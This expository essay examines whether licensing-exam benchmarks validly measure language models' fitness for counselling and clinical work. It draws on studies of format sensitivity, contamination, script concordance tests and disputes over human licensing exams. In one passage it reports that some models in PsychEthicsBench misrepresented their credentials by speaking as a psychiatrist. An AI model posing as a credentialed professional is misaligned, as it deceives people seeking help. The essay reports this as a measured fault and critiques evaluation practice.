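Bedi and colleagues asked six models to reason step by step before answering. When the form of the questions changed, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 81% to 43%. Scores fell much less for two reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, and OpenAI's o3-mini from 96% to 79%. The other three models, including GPT-4o, lost between 26 and 37 points. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's loss runs from about 3 to 19 points.

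An exam format can also make a model look worse than it is. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers. In a structured test, the service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) replied that the exam-style format caused this result, since people don't consult a chatbot that way. The wording of the prompt can also affect scores. Lasik and colleagues found that an earlier prompt, which included "Correct answer is B" as a sample of the required format, biased some models towards particular letters. With a plainer prompt and limits on what the models could output, the average score of one Polish model, PLLuM 70B, rose from 39% to 57% on the same questions.

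### Choosing an ethical answer and writing one

*PsychEthicsBench* (Shen, Fong and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison closest to counselling. The researchers collected 392 ethical principles from Australian codes and policies for psychologists and psychiatrists. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then generated multiple-choice and open questions from these principles, following instructions that a psychologist and a psychiatrist had helped to write. The final set has 1,377 multiple-choice questions, including 63 from an exam-preparation book, and 2,612 open questions. The open questions are messages from patients, practitioners or third parties such as parents, many of whom ask for something a professional should handle with care.

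GPT-5-mini marked the open answers. To count as ethical, an answer had to be of adequate quality and free of eight kinds of violation, including breaches of confidentiality, false claims, disrespect and pretended credentials. Shen and colleagues tested 14 models, none with more than 14 billion parameters. Six of them show the range of results:

| Model | Multiple-choice questions correct | Open answers judged ethical |
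|---|---|---|
| Meditron3 14B (medical) | 81% | 69% |
| Baichuan-M1 14B (medical) | 78% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 14B (general) | 75% | 85% |
| Med42 8B (medical) | 62% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B (general) | 59% | 60% |
| MentalLLaMA 13B (mental health) | 21% | 61% |

The two rankings of the 14 models are fairly similar. Their rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order. A model's multiple-choice score therefore helps predict its score on the open questions, but the exceptions are large enough to matter to someone choosing a single model. Med42 did slightly better than Llama 3 8B, the model it was built on, at picking the ethical option but far worse at writing an ethical reply. MentalLLaMA did the reverse, possibly because it had trouble with the multiple-choice format.

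The two sets share principles but not individual questions, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the effect of removing the options. The open questions did expose faults that no multiple-choice test could have caught, because a model taking one only picks a letter. For models such as SQPsychLLM 8B and Llama 2 13B, more than 38% of the open answers misrepresented the model's credentials, for instance by speaking as a psychiatrist. Nearly all the models also referred to American institutions, although the prompt had specified Australia, and some answers gave the number of a US suicide hotline.

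The scoring checks for violations, so a reply can pass without being much help to the person who receives it, such as the man with the car.

### Questions the model has seen before

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which includes practice questions, answer keys, flashcards and forum posts about exams. A model may therefore have seen a test question and its answer during training. Researchers call this contamination. It raises the score without showing that the model could answer a new question on the same subject.

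The Data Contamination Quiz tests whether a model was trained on an exam question. The model is given the original question and several reworded copies, and has to pick the original. If it does so more often than its other biases would explain, the question was probably in its training data. Another way to check is to compare the model's scores on old questions with its scores on questions written after its training ended.

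Lasik and colleagues combined the two. They ran the quiz on 200 questions from each of three editions of the Polish medical and dental exams. For Llama 3.3 70B, estimated contamination was about 18% for the 2015 edition, 19% for 2020 and between 13.5% and 18% for 2026. But Llama 3.3 came out in 2024, so its training data can't include questions first published in 2026. Unless the examiners reused old questions, most of the estimate must be error. Lasik and colleagues conclude that contamination was limited and doesn't account for the falls in scores when they altered the questions.

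Both counselling benchmarks are exposed to this problem because they use practice material that is public or may circulate online. Zeng's rewording of the PsychCounsel-Bench questions only partly fixes it, since a model that has seen a question about Eysenck's personality dimensions may still remember the answer when the wording changes. The accuracy scores alone cannot show how much of GPT-4o's 94% came from questions it had seen.

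PsychEthicsBench offers some indirect evidence that good scores don't require memorised questions. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, generated all but 63 of its multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5 14B came out in 2024, before those questions existed, and still got 75% right. Its training data may well have included the Australian codes of ethics, which Australian psychologists have also read.

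### Questions on which experts disagree

An exam question without multiple-choice options still has one official answer. Counsellors often have to act when there is no official answer, and medical educators test this kind of judgment with the script concordance test. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) explain how to build one in *Script Concordance Tests*. Each item gives a short case, a possible diagnosis or course of action, and then a new piece of information. The candidate rates how the new information affects that possibility, from −2 (much weaker) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much stronger).

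A panel of experienced practitioners answers the same items, each working alone. The credit for an answer depends on how many of them chose it:

credit = panellists who chose this answer / panellists who chose the most popular answer

In an invented example, a counsellor thinks a client may be at risk of suicide and then learns that the client has booked a holiday for next month. Of 15 panel members, eight find the holiday slightly reassuring and choose −1, five choose 0, and two choose −2. A candidate who answers −1 gets the full mark. An answer of 0 earns 5/8, or 0.63, and an answer of −2, which treats the holiday as proof of safety, earns 2/8, or 0.25. Either positive answer earns nothing.

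Fournier and colleagues want questions that divide the experts somewhat, which would be a flaw in an ordinary exam, because items with a moderate spread of expert answers are better at separating experienced candidates from beginners. They also acknowledge that specialists still debate the scoring, which rewards agreement with the experts even though they can all be wrong.

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues gave language models 750 such items from ten medical datasets. They also had results on those datasets from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors). In the early version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025), GPT-4o did best of four models, with 63.6%. The version published in the journal NEJM AI covers ten models. PcMED Project's *Do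 LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists five of the scores: 67.8% for OpenAI's o3, the best, then 63.9% for GPT-4o, 58.2% for o1-preview, 55.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 52.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These figures aren't comparable to a 94% on multiple-choice questions, because even an expert loses marks whenever most of the panel disagrees. The human results are a better comparison. On several of the tests, the models matched or beat the students, but they did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

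The pattern of the errors is more worrying than the totals. The models chose the ends of the scale too often. They also treated irrelevant new details as important about 90% of the time, according to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*. A counsellor with the same fault would treat the holiday booking as conclusive, or interpret every mention of paperwork as a threat.

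Even this test gives a model more help than a client would, because it states which possibility to consider and which fact is new. It can therefore measure how the model weighs a hint of suicide, but not whether the model would have noticed the hint.

### Whether reasoning models lose less

Most of the models that lost 20 or 30 points in these experiments were answering without much reasoning. Lasik and colleagues tested no flagship commercial model, and they mostly restricted answers to letters and numbers, which apparently left the models no room to work through the questions. The results of Bedi and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend less on the form of a question, since the two they tested lost the fewest points.

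When "none" replaced the right answer, DeepSeek-R1 lost the least and GPT-4o lost at least 26 points, but on McCoy's script concordance items DeepSeek-R1 scored eight points below GPT-4o. Working through a problem at length seems to help a model reject four wrong answers. It doesn't reliably help a model judge how much a new fact should change a conclusion, although o3, also a reasoning model, scored highest on the script concordance items.

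Mehandru and colleagues tested newer models on a similar task, with 194 cases based on real emergency-room records. At each step, the model received a new finding, rated its effect on the possible diagnoses and ranked them again. GPT-5.2's agreement with the physicians' ratings was 0.677, and 0.676 in its reasoning mode, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the diagnoses slightly but significantly worse with reasoning than without.

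Two physicians working independently gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. Their final rankings of the diagnoses correlated at 0.77, while GPT-5.2's ranking correlated at 0.63 with the ranking the physicians agreed on. The model agreed less with the physicians than they did with each other, but full agreement should not be expected on this task.

When Mehandru and colleagues added the physicians' written reasons to the prompt, GPT-5.2 put the right diagnosis first in 85% of cases, up from 70%. They suggest that the model had the medical knowledge but struggled to apply it as evidence came in. The reasons may also have revealed the answer, since one example in the paper names the least likely diagnosis. The model was right only 61% of the time when it got all the evidence at once and chose from a list of five diagnoses, so receiving the evidence in steps did not in itself hurt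 its performance.

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao et al., 2026) found that reasoning models had a clear advantage on medical cases that unfold in stages but have fixed answers, and that newer models generally did better. Multiple-choice questions give the test-taker a list of possible answers. The 21 models tested were good at naming the final diagnosis, but when they had to list the possible diagnoses themselves, they failed to produce a suitable list more than 80% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group.

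## Whether a pass means for a model what it means for a person

PsychCounsel-Bench argues by analogy that models should have to pass an exam because human counsellors must pass one before practising. Zeng treats the pass as a first step towards deciding whether a model can do a counsellor's work. The analogy works only if a pass is evidence of the same thing for a model as for a person. Testing specialists can check this by separating the inferences that lead from a set of answers to a licence.

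Michael Kane, a measurement theorist who has written widely on licensing exams, gave the main statement of this method in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, apply it to licensing. Four inferences connect the answers to the licence:

- Scoring: the score accurately reflects how the candidate did on these questions.
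- Generalisation: the candidate would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.
- Extrapolation: someone who does well on such questions will do well in practice.
- Decision: what we have inferred about the candidate justifies a licence.

Margolis and colleagues compare this to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Excellent evidence that a score is accurate can't make up for a lack of evidence that the score relates to practice.

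### From answers to a score

An exam score means little unless candidates sit the exam under the same conditions and haven't seen the questions beforehand. Testing organisations therefore check identities, watch the candidates and limit their time. Margolis and colleagues point out that the result would be meaningless if a layperson could pass by looking up the answers with no time limit.

A model is like a layperson who takes the exam with a library at hand, because its training covered much of what the library holds. But the layperson leaves the library behind after the exam, while the model keeps what it learned in every conversation. Its broad training therefore doesn't make its score misleading, though training on the exam questions themselves would, just as buying the questions in advance would for a person.

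Retakes also let more unqualified candidates pass. Someone with a 30% chance of passing each attempt has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. Researchers create a similar effect if they try several prompts and count the best result, because a model near the pass mark, such as Llama 3 8B on CounselingBench, may pass with one prompt and fail with another.

A low score doesn't always show a lack of knowledge either. A child may leave a spelling test blank because they didn't hear the words. The four identical scores of 26.2% on PsychCounsel-Bench are also poor evidence of what those models know.

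### From the score to other questions

Any exam is a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. NBCC fixes the share of questions from each domain so that the sample resembles the whole, and 160 scored questions are enough for a fairly stable result. Zeng's benchmark has 2,252 questions, so it has even less error from chance. But Zeng took most of them from whatever exam material was public, so the sample can still be unrepresentative despite its size.

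The questions may also be a poor sample for models in particular. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, gives an example from mathematics. The AIME, a US competition exam, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers, which are hard for language models.

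Exam writers leave out what they can take for granted in people. The NCE has no questions that check whether candidates will remember at the end of a session what the client told them at the start, or whether they will give the same advice if the client phrases a question differently. Nearly every graduate can do these things. Researchers can't assume that a model can, and they can't find out from its score on the existing questions.

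### From questions to practice

Knowing the right thing to do on a multiple-choice test doesn't guarantee doing it with a client, but researchers have found links between doctors' exam scores and the quality of their care. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar link in models in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*.

The researchers used MedQA, a benchmark of questions from the US medical licensing exam, and patient records from a large academic hospital. For each question with a drug or a diagnosis as its answer, they found ten notes in which a doctor's plan for the patient named the same drug or diagnosis. They then compared each model's accuracy on the questions with its accuracy on the matching cases, and calculated how often a model was right about a case when it had answered the matching question correctly.

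The last column of the table gives the model's accuracy on cases where it got the matching question wrong. Alaa and colleagues don't report this figure, but it can be calculated approximately from the others. For PMY MedLlama, 0.36 = 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × *w*, where *w* is the missing figure, so *w* is about 0.09.

| Model | MedQA questions | Real cases | Cases whose question it got right | Cases whose question it got wrong |
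|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 40% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict success on a similar real case. That is fair, since every model except Llama 3 failed more than half of the cases whose matching question it had answered correctly. But the exam answers had some predictive value, as the last column shows that four of the seven models did at least twice as well on a case when they had got the matching question right.

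MedQA scores did not help in choosing between the models, since the rank correlation between the first two columns is about zero. Llama 3 was second to last on the questions but first on the cases, while GPT-4 was second on the questions and second to last on the cases. GPT-4's result is hard to interpret because it often gave no answer when shown a real note. The comparison also covers only seven models, all now old, which is too few to be conclusive.

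The fall in accuracy from questions to cases has several possible causes. The cases came without answer options, and the notes contained far more medical detail than the exam questions, much of it irrelevant to the decision. Alaa and colleagues also acknowledge that two patients who need the same drug may not be very similar. Nobody has done a comparable study with counselling questions and real clients.

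### From practice to a licence

A state doesn't license anyone on an exam score alone. Kane explains in *What the Bar Examination Must Achieve* (The Bar Examiner, 2012) that licensing exams leave out much of what a professional needs, such as honesty, diligence and social skills. Kane was writing about lawyers, but the same is true of the NCE. In *The Role of Licensure Tests*, also in The Bar Examiner, Kane describes the degree and the exam as complementary, giving more assurance together than either would alone. Teachers see a student's work over several years, but their standards vary. The exam holds everyone to one standard, but it can test only a few skills.

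The main reason to doubt that a pass means the same thing for a model is that human candidates have experience the exam doesn't test. A graduate who sits the NCE has usually counselled clients under supervision, and has had twenty years or more of family, friendship and argument. They can probably tell when someone who says "I'm fine" is not. The exam only has to check whether they know enough, because other people and other requirements deal with the rest.

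Alaa and colleagues note that test developers refined medical licensing exams over decades by observing how people perform. They see no compelling reason to think the exams serve the same purpose for models.

A model may, however, have learned a good deal about comforting someone. Its training text includes a vast number of human conversations, and developers train it further on people's judgments of its replies. But the exam doesn't check whether it has learned this, so that needs a separate test.

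### An invented example

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a candidate is fit to practise after a pass:

P(fit | pass) = P(pass | fit) × P(fit) / [P(pass | fit) × P(fit) + P(pass | unfit) × P(unfit)]

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 80% of graduates are fit to practise, and that fit graduates pass 95% of the time and unfit ones 40% of the time. Suppose also that 10% of models are fit, and that every model, fit or not, has a 99% chance of passing. With 1,000 of each:

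| | Graduates | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to practise | 800 | 100 |
| Fit and pass | 760 | 99 |
| Unfit and pass | 80 | 891 |
| Total passes | 840 | 990 |
| Share of passes that are fit | 90% | 10% |

A pass raises a graduate's chance of being fit from 80% to about 90%. A model's chance stays at 10%.

People may well disagree about the 10%, since nobody knows how many models are fit to counsel. But if 80% were fit, a pass would leave the figure at 80% as long as fit and unfit models both still passed 99% of the time. If fit and unfit models passed at the same rates as fit and unfit graduates, a pass would raise the chance that a model is fit from 10% to about 21%.

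The answer depends on whether models that would counsel badly also tend to fail the exam. On PsychCounsel-Bench, almost every model with a credible score was above 70%, so a pass hardly distinguishes between them. The score itself may be more informative, since in PsychEthicsBench the models that did better on multiple-choice questions also tended to write more ethical answers. The example probably understates the exam's value when the models vary widely in ability, but it may be about right for a group of leading models that all score above 90%.

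Researchers can't measure all these rates for people because, as Kane points out in The Bar Examiner, candidates who fail never get to practise. Licensing bodies therefore rely mostly on evidence that the exam covers the right content. Researchers who study models can give simulated clients both to models that passed the exam and to models that failed, and see whether the two groups differ.

### What a test leaves out and what it rewards by mistake

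Measurement theorists recognise two classic faults in tests. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. A driving test with no parking has this fault. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores depend partly on something else. This happens when a maths test is written in such difficult English that it partly tests reading.

The NCE does not test live conversation. This omission matters less for graduates, whom supervisors observe, than for models, which have no other check on that skill.

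Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, argue that medical exams omit the hardest part of a consultation, which is finding out what the patient hasn't mentioned. Their subject is triage, or deciding how urgently a patient needs care. They imagine a 41-year-old woman who tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that it reached its worst within seconds, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. An exam question would include this detail, but here the chatbot would have to ask how quickly the pain came on.

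Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. The models classed 5.2% of cases as not yet decidable when they had the full history, and only 13.8% when they had a fifth of the information. A counsellor who noticed missing information this rarely could overlook a client's drinking or a violent partner.

The paper goes too far when it claims that a licensing score "points the wrong way" as evidence of fitness for triage. Its evidence shows that exams don't test whether a model asks the right questions, but not that models with higher scores ask worse ones. Most of its authors are affiliated with the company Atman Labs.

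An exam total can also hide a serious gap in something the exam does cover. Only 13 of the NCE's 160 scored questions concern core counselling attributes, so a candidate could get all 13 wrong and still score 92%. Medical models appear to have gaps of this kind. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes a study by Ismail and colleagues in which clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios and 184 weighted criteria for a good answer. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those that mattered most for safety.

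Scores are also affected by things other than counselling knowledge, and these differ between people and models. A course in exam tactics can raise a person's score, and nerves can lower it. Models can gain marks by recognising a question from their training or guessing from the wording of the options, and lose them by answering in the wrong format. Bean and colleagues found that 21% of benchmarks require a structured output format, which can itself be difficult for a model. They advise researchers to validate the program that reads the answers. This check would probably have exposed the problem behind the four scores of 26.2%.

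Researchers can look for both faults by comparing a test with other tests. The test should give results similar to those of other measures of the same ability (convergent validity) and different from those of measures of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. A researcher could compare Zeng's ranking of models on PsychCounsel-Bench with the same models' ranking on a general knowledge quiz. If the two rankings were almost identical, the benchmark would probably be measuring general ability more than anything specific to counselling.

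### How often benchmark developers check validity

Checks like these are far from routine. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 53% of the papers offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 32% included a comparison with people. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 38% drew on human exams or other existing sources. These figures are approximate because when two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately well.

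PsychCounsel-Bench does not meet several of these criteria. It reuses exam material, and Zeng's paper includes no human participants, significance tests or check for contamination.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) checked 56 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria. Of these benchmarks, 88% did nothing about contamination, 55% had no clear data audit or expert review, and 45% did not build safety and fairness into the design. A third measured only one thing, such as accuracy. A language model proposed the scores, and three researchers reviewed and corrected them. The scores were based on published material, so a developer who ran a check without reporting it would have got no credit.

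Chen and colleagues say researchers rely on exam questions because they are much easier to obtain than clinical data. This fits a review that Sivanathan and colleagues cite, which found that only 5% of 519 evaluations of language models in medicine up to early 2024 used data from real patient care.

### The case for exam benchmarks

PsychCounsel-Bench also has the advantage of convenience. Anyone can run a new model through it at little cost, and every model gets the same questions. Alaa and colleagues, despite their criticism, call public benchmarks indispensable and credit them with much of the progress in computer vision. Researchers usually have to install a model in a clinic to find out whether it is useful there, and most can't do that. Simulated patients are easier to arrange, but a simulation is also an artificial test and needs evidence of its own validity.

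More realistic tests can be less reliable, too. In The Bar Examiner, Kane recalls that the US National Board of Medical Examiners spent three years trying to develop a reliable bedside test for medical students. When two examiners each watched the same student with a different patient, their ratings agreed no better than chance. A rating from a single session may reflect the examiner or the patient more than the student. An exam with 160 questions and an answer key largely avoids this problem.

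An exam benchmark is also tied to a professional standard, because licensing exams cover the tasks that working counsellors consider important. A test that an AI company designed for its own product might leave out tasks the product does badly.

Knowledge also matters in its own right. A warm and attentive counsellor who doesn't know that sudden withdrawal from alcohol can kill might encourage a heavy drinker to stop overnight. A model that often fails such questions is unsafe, however kind it sounds. An inexpensive test that identifies such a model early saves time.

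Bayes' rule can show the value of this screening. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 models are fit, but that half of the 900 unfit ones are weak models with only a 20% chance of passing. The other models still pass 99% of the time. The exam would then remove about 365 unfit models and only one fit model. A pass would raise a model's chance of being fit from 10% to only about 16%, but researchers would have over a third fewer models to put through expensive tests.

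### Necessary but not sufficient

Zeng calls a pass necessary but not sufficient for competent counselling. The claim that a pass is not sufficient is uncontroversial, including among specialists in human licensing. *Testing Basics*, a brief on the US bar exam, describes a pass as evidence of minimum knowledge and skill, but not enough to show that a candidate is adequately prepared.

It is less clear whether a pass is necessary. The law requires people to pass before they can get a counselling licence, but an exam result can overstate a model's ability or understate it. MentalLLaMA, for example, answered most of the multiple-choice questions in PsychEthicsBench wrongly, but most of its written answers were ethical.

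Whether the tested knowledge is necessary also depends on the job. The NCE covers everything a newly licensed counsellor might have to do, including assessment, career counselling and group work. A model that only offers supportive conversation to lonely people needs little of this. Margolis and colleagues describe a similar dispute over human licensing in Utah, where a woman who braided African hair challenged a rule that she needed a cosmetology licence. The court sided with her because her service was outside the board's interest in protecting the public.

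Supportive conversation is harder to keep within a limited role than hair braiding is. Someone who starts by talking about loneliness may go on to mention an overdose, and the model has to recognise the danger and direct the person to help. Even a limited role therefore requires some of the knowledge the exam tests, mainly about risk, confidentiality and when to refer someone to a professional. The overall result doesn't show whether a model has this knowledge, because a model could pass without it, or have it and still fail because of poor answers on career theory. A separate score for risk, confidentiality and referral would be more useful than the total.

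A limited role is also easier to test directly. Kane argues in The Bar Examiner that observing candidates at work is impractical for a profession as varied as law, and works best when the licence covers a narrow range of tasks. If a model is meant only to keep people company and recognise emergencies, researchers could observe many of its conversations, including some in which the person is in danger.

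## Whether exam scores predict good practice in human clinicians

A high exam score would be stronger evidence of a model's counselling ability if people with high scores made better counsellors. Nobody appears to have published a study that links scores on the NCE or the NCMHCE to how counsellors' clients fare. There is more research on the licensing exam for psychologists, but it mostly compares scores with things other than client outcomes. A multiple-choice exam measures few of the predictors researchers have found of whether clients improve.

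### The counselling exams

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal agency, received a complaint that licensing requirements were keeping people out of a profession with too few workers. Afterwards, researchers for AHRQ's *Regulatory Standards in Behavioral Health Professions* searched two databases for studies of how counsellors' credential requirements, including test difficulty, relate to patient outcomes. They found none from June 2018 to June 2023.

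That search was limited and could have missed older work, but Benjamin Caldwell, a California therapist who writes about licensing, had already reported the same gap. He wrote in a blog post, *Licensing exams get a failing grade* (Caldwell, 2015), that no study of psychotherapists had correlated exam scores with safe or effective practice. Caldwell is an outspoken critic of the exams, although the company behind the blog sells preparation courses for them.

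In *Identifying Effective Counselors*, Callender (2005) compared students' scores on a related test, the Counselor Preparation Comprehensive Examination, with their grades and their teachers' ratings of them. Many master's programmes use this exam. Teachers' ratings are closer to practice than exam scores are, but they don't measure whether clients got better.

NBCC relies instead on its surveys of what counsellors do. The survey behind the current NCE covered more than 16,000 counsellors, according to NBCC's *NCE Applicant Handbook for National Certification*. NBCC quotes a testing specialist as saying that such an analysis "may be the single most important piece of evidence" for the validity of a credentialing exam. Psychologists have argued in print about whether such evidence is enough.

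### The dispute over the psychologists' exam

Psychologists in the United States and Canada take the Examination for Professional Practice in Psychology (EPPP), owned by the Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards (ASPPB). The original exam is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Around 2009, ASPPB began work on a skills assessment that would "even more effectively measure entry-level competence". This became the EPPP Part 2, which covers six competencies, including ethical practice and relational competence (the ability to work well with other people).

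In 2020, Callahan, Bell and colleagues, in *The Enhanced Examination for Professional Practice in Psychology*, asked what evidence supported the new part. They compared ASPPB's published plans with the kinds of evidence that appear in recent articles on new psychological tests. These are some of the kinds they considered:

| Kind of evidence | What it would show about Part 2 | Share of articles reporting it | In ASPPB's plans? |
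|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The questions match the tasks in a survey of the job | 55% | Yes |
| Structural | Questions on different competencies form distinct scales | 90% | No |
| Discriminant | Scores don't just reflect general test-taking skill or social background | 85% | No |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other measures of competence | 75% | No |
| Incremental | Part 2 predicts clinical performance better than Part 1 alone | 20% | No |
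| Predictive | Scores forecast later complaints, discipline or dismissal | 10% | No |
| Known groups | Psychologists with a disciplinary record score lower | 10% | No |

Structural evidence matters for a skill such as relational competence. If candidates' scores on the questions meant to test that skill rise and fall with their scores on all the others, the exam may be measuring general knowledge or reasoning instead.

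The table also shows that predictive evidence is rare in psychological testing. Callahan and colleagues agreed with ASPPB that such evidence would be hard to obtain without tracking psychologists throughout their careers, and they suggested cheaper studies. Researchers could recruit psychologists whom a board has disciplined and pay them to take the exam, or compare scores with performance in simulated sessions. They could also give the exam to people with doctorates in unrelated subjects such as engineering, because if those people did well, the exam could hardly be measuring clinical skill.

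In 2021, the exam body replied in *American Psychologist* that content validity is the proper standard for licensing exams. This defence is reasonable if a pass is meant only as evidence of knowledge, but not if it is meant to predict how clients will do.

There is good evidence that the original exam measures something people learn in psychology training. Callahan and colleagues describe early studies in which people with PhDs in psychology scored highest on average, followed by those with master's degrees and then undergraduates. Candidates also pass more often when they sit the exam soon after their coursework. These results are consistent with the exam testing academic knowledge, but they don't show that people with higher scores are better therapists.

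Pass rates also differ widely between racial and ethnic groups. Callahan and colleagues cite data on 4,892 candidates in one large state, where 38.5% of Black candidates and 35.6% of Hispanic candidates failed on their first attempt, compared with 14.1% of white candidates. The gap alone doesn't prove that the questions are biased, because candidates may have had unequal access to training and time to study. But it makes the missing evidence on whether scores predict good practice more important, since an exam that excludes people at such different rates should at least exclude those who would practise badly.

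### What EPPP scores go with

In *The Competency Pipeline*, a dissertation that Callahan supervised, Ortiz (2023) followed up people who had taken part in earlier studies as doctoral students in psychology. Of 977 eligible people, 190 took part, seven to ten years after their doctorates. They reported their EPPP scores and rated their own competence on a sliding scale. Ortiz already had data on their training from before the internship that doctoral students in clinical psychology must complete.

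| Measure | Correlation with EPPP score |
|---|---|
| Quantitative score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) | 0.41 |
| Socioeconomic status of the family they grew up in | 0.39 |
| Verbal score on the GRE | 0.31 |
| Self-rated integrity, early in career | 0.26 |
| Self-rated evidence-based practice, early in career | 0.21 |
| Number of publications before internship | 0.02 |
| Hours of therapy and assessment before internship | −0.17 |
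| Self-rated clinical competence before internship | −0.18 |
| Self-rated management ability, early in career | −0.23 |
| Student debt | −0.37 |

Ortiz found that exam scores had their strongest positive correlations with family background and with a test of general academic ability that many graduate schools used for admissions. People who had spent more hours with clients did not score higher. Ortiz also found no significant link between scores and self-rated ability in relationships, assessment or intervention, which are central to a therapist's work.

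These figures are less precise than a sample of 190 suggests, because far fewer people reported their scores. The correlation with family background comes from 45 people, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.61. The sample sizes implied by the statistical tests also don't match those given in the text. Ortiz compared EPPP scores with dozens of other measures, so some of the weaker correlations, such as the negative one with management, could easily be due to chance.

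Ortiz concludes that the EPPP is better described as a reliable measure of socioeconomic status than as a measure of competence. The data don't support this. A correlation of 0.39 means that family background accounts for only about 15% of the variance in scores. The study also had no independent measure of competence. Self-ratings are a weak substitute because poor therapists may not know they are poor, and hours of practice are a poor measure of what someone learned from them. Ortiz acknowledges that the exam may be a better indicator of quality than the hours are.

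Another study published in 2023 also found that differences in EPPP scores reflected things the exam isn't meant to measure more than things it is. Neither study shows how the psychologists' clients fared.

### How the skills exam lost its mandate

ASPPB announced the EPPP Part 2 in 2015 and at first wanted every board to require it. It dropped the requirement in 2018 after several boards objected, then brought it back in 2022 with a deadline of 1 January 2026, according to Psychotherapy Notes' *ASPPB gives up on requiring Psychology licensing boards to use the EPPP*. Boards that refused Part 2 would have lost access to the knowledge exam.

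The main objections to the new part were its cost and lack of validation. Each attempt cost $450, on top of the existing exam. In 2018, ten training councils and professional organisations, representing about 800 doctoral programmes and clinics, told ASPPB that its launch plans were premature. In June 2024, the Texas psychology board complained to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, that the mandate created an unnecessary barrier to the profession. Texas also began researching the cost of its own, cheaper exam (The Texas Tribune, 2024).

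ASPPB paused the mandate in October 2024, according to *Update on Changes to the EPPP*, a notice from the American Board of Professional Psychology. ASPPB still offers Part 2 to boards that want it, but is developing a single exam to assess both knowledge and skills. It plans to test the new version in spring 2027 and introduce it that autumn. From April 2028, this will be the only version available and will cost $650, according to ASPPB's *EPPP Blueprint Launch Timelines*.

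ASPPB says candidates will take the new exam on a computer in a single day, and the question types will include multiple choice with three or four options. Candidates will not have to talk with a real or simulated client. Callahan and colleagues had noticed the same ambiguity in Part 2, which ASPPB's representatives sometimes called a test of skills and sometimes a test of applied knowledge. Applied knowledge is still at the "knows how" level of Miller's pyramid.

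The pause doesn't show that Part 2 was a bad test. ASPPB paused it because of cost, politics and a possible competition case, before anyone had done the studies that would have settled the question. ASPPB did expect at least 95% of those who passed Part 1 to pass Part 2 as well, which Callahan and colleagues took as a sign that the two were redundant. But the second exam would still have been worth having if the rest were people who knew the textbook and treated clients badly.

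### What does predict how clients fare

Some therapists get better results than others, even with similar clients. In a 2013 review of 46 studies, Scott Baldwin and Zac Imel estimated that differences between therapists account for about 5% of the variance in client outcomes. The share was about 3% in clinical trials, where therapists usually have special training and follow a manual, and 7% in ordinary practice. Most of the rest comes from the clients, their circumstances and measurement error. But 5% is enough to matter to someone who sees one of the least effective therapists.

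A more familiar predictor of therapy outcomes is the working alliance, which is the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy. In a 2018 meta-analysis of 295 studies with more than 30,000 clients, Christoph Flückiger and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome. The correlation was almost the same for therapy over the internet.

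Robert Elliott and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.28, this time between a therapist's empathy and the client's outcome, in a 2018 meta-analysis of 82 samples with 6,138 clients. Ratings of empathy by clients, observers or therapists predicted outcomes better than tests of empathic accuracy, in which therapists try to work out what a client is thinking or feeling. What a therapist does with a correct guess seems to help clients more than the guess itself. A multiple-choice question about empathy, such as the sample question NBCC publishes, is even further from what clients experience than an accuracy test is.

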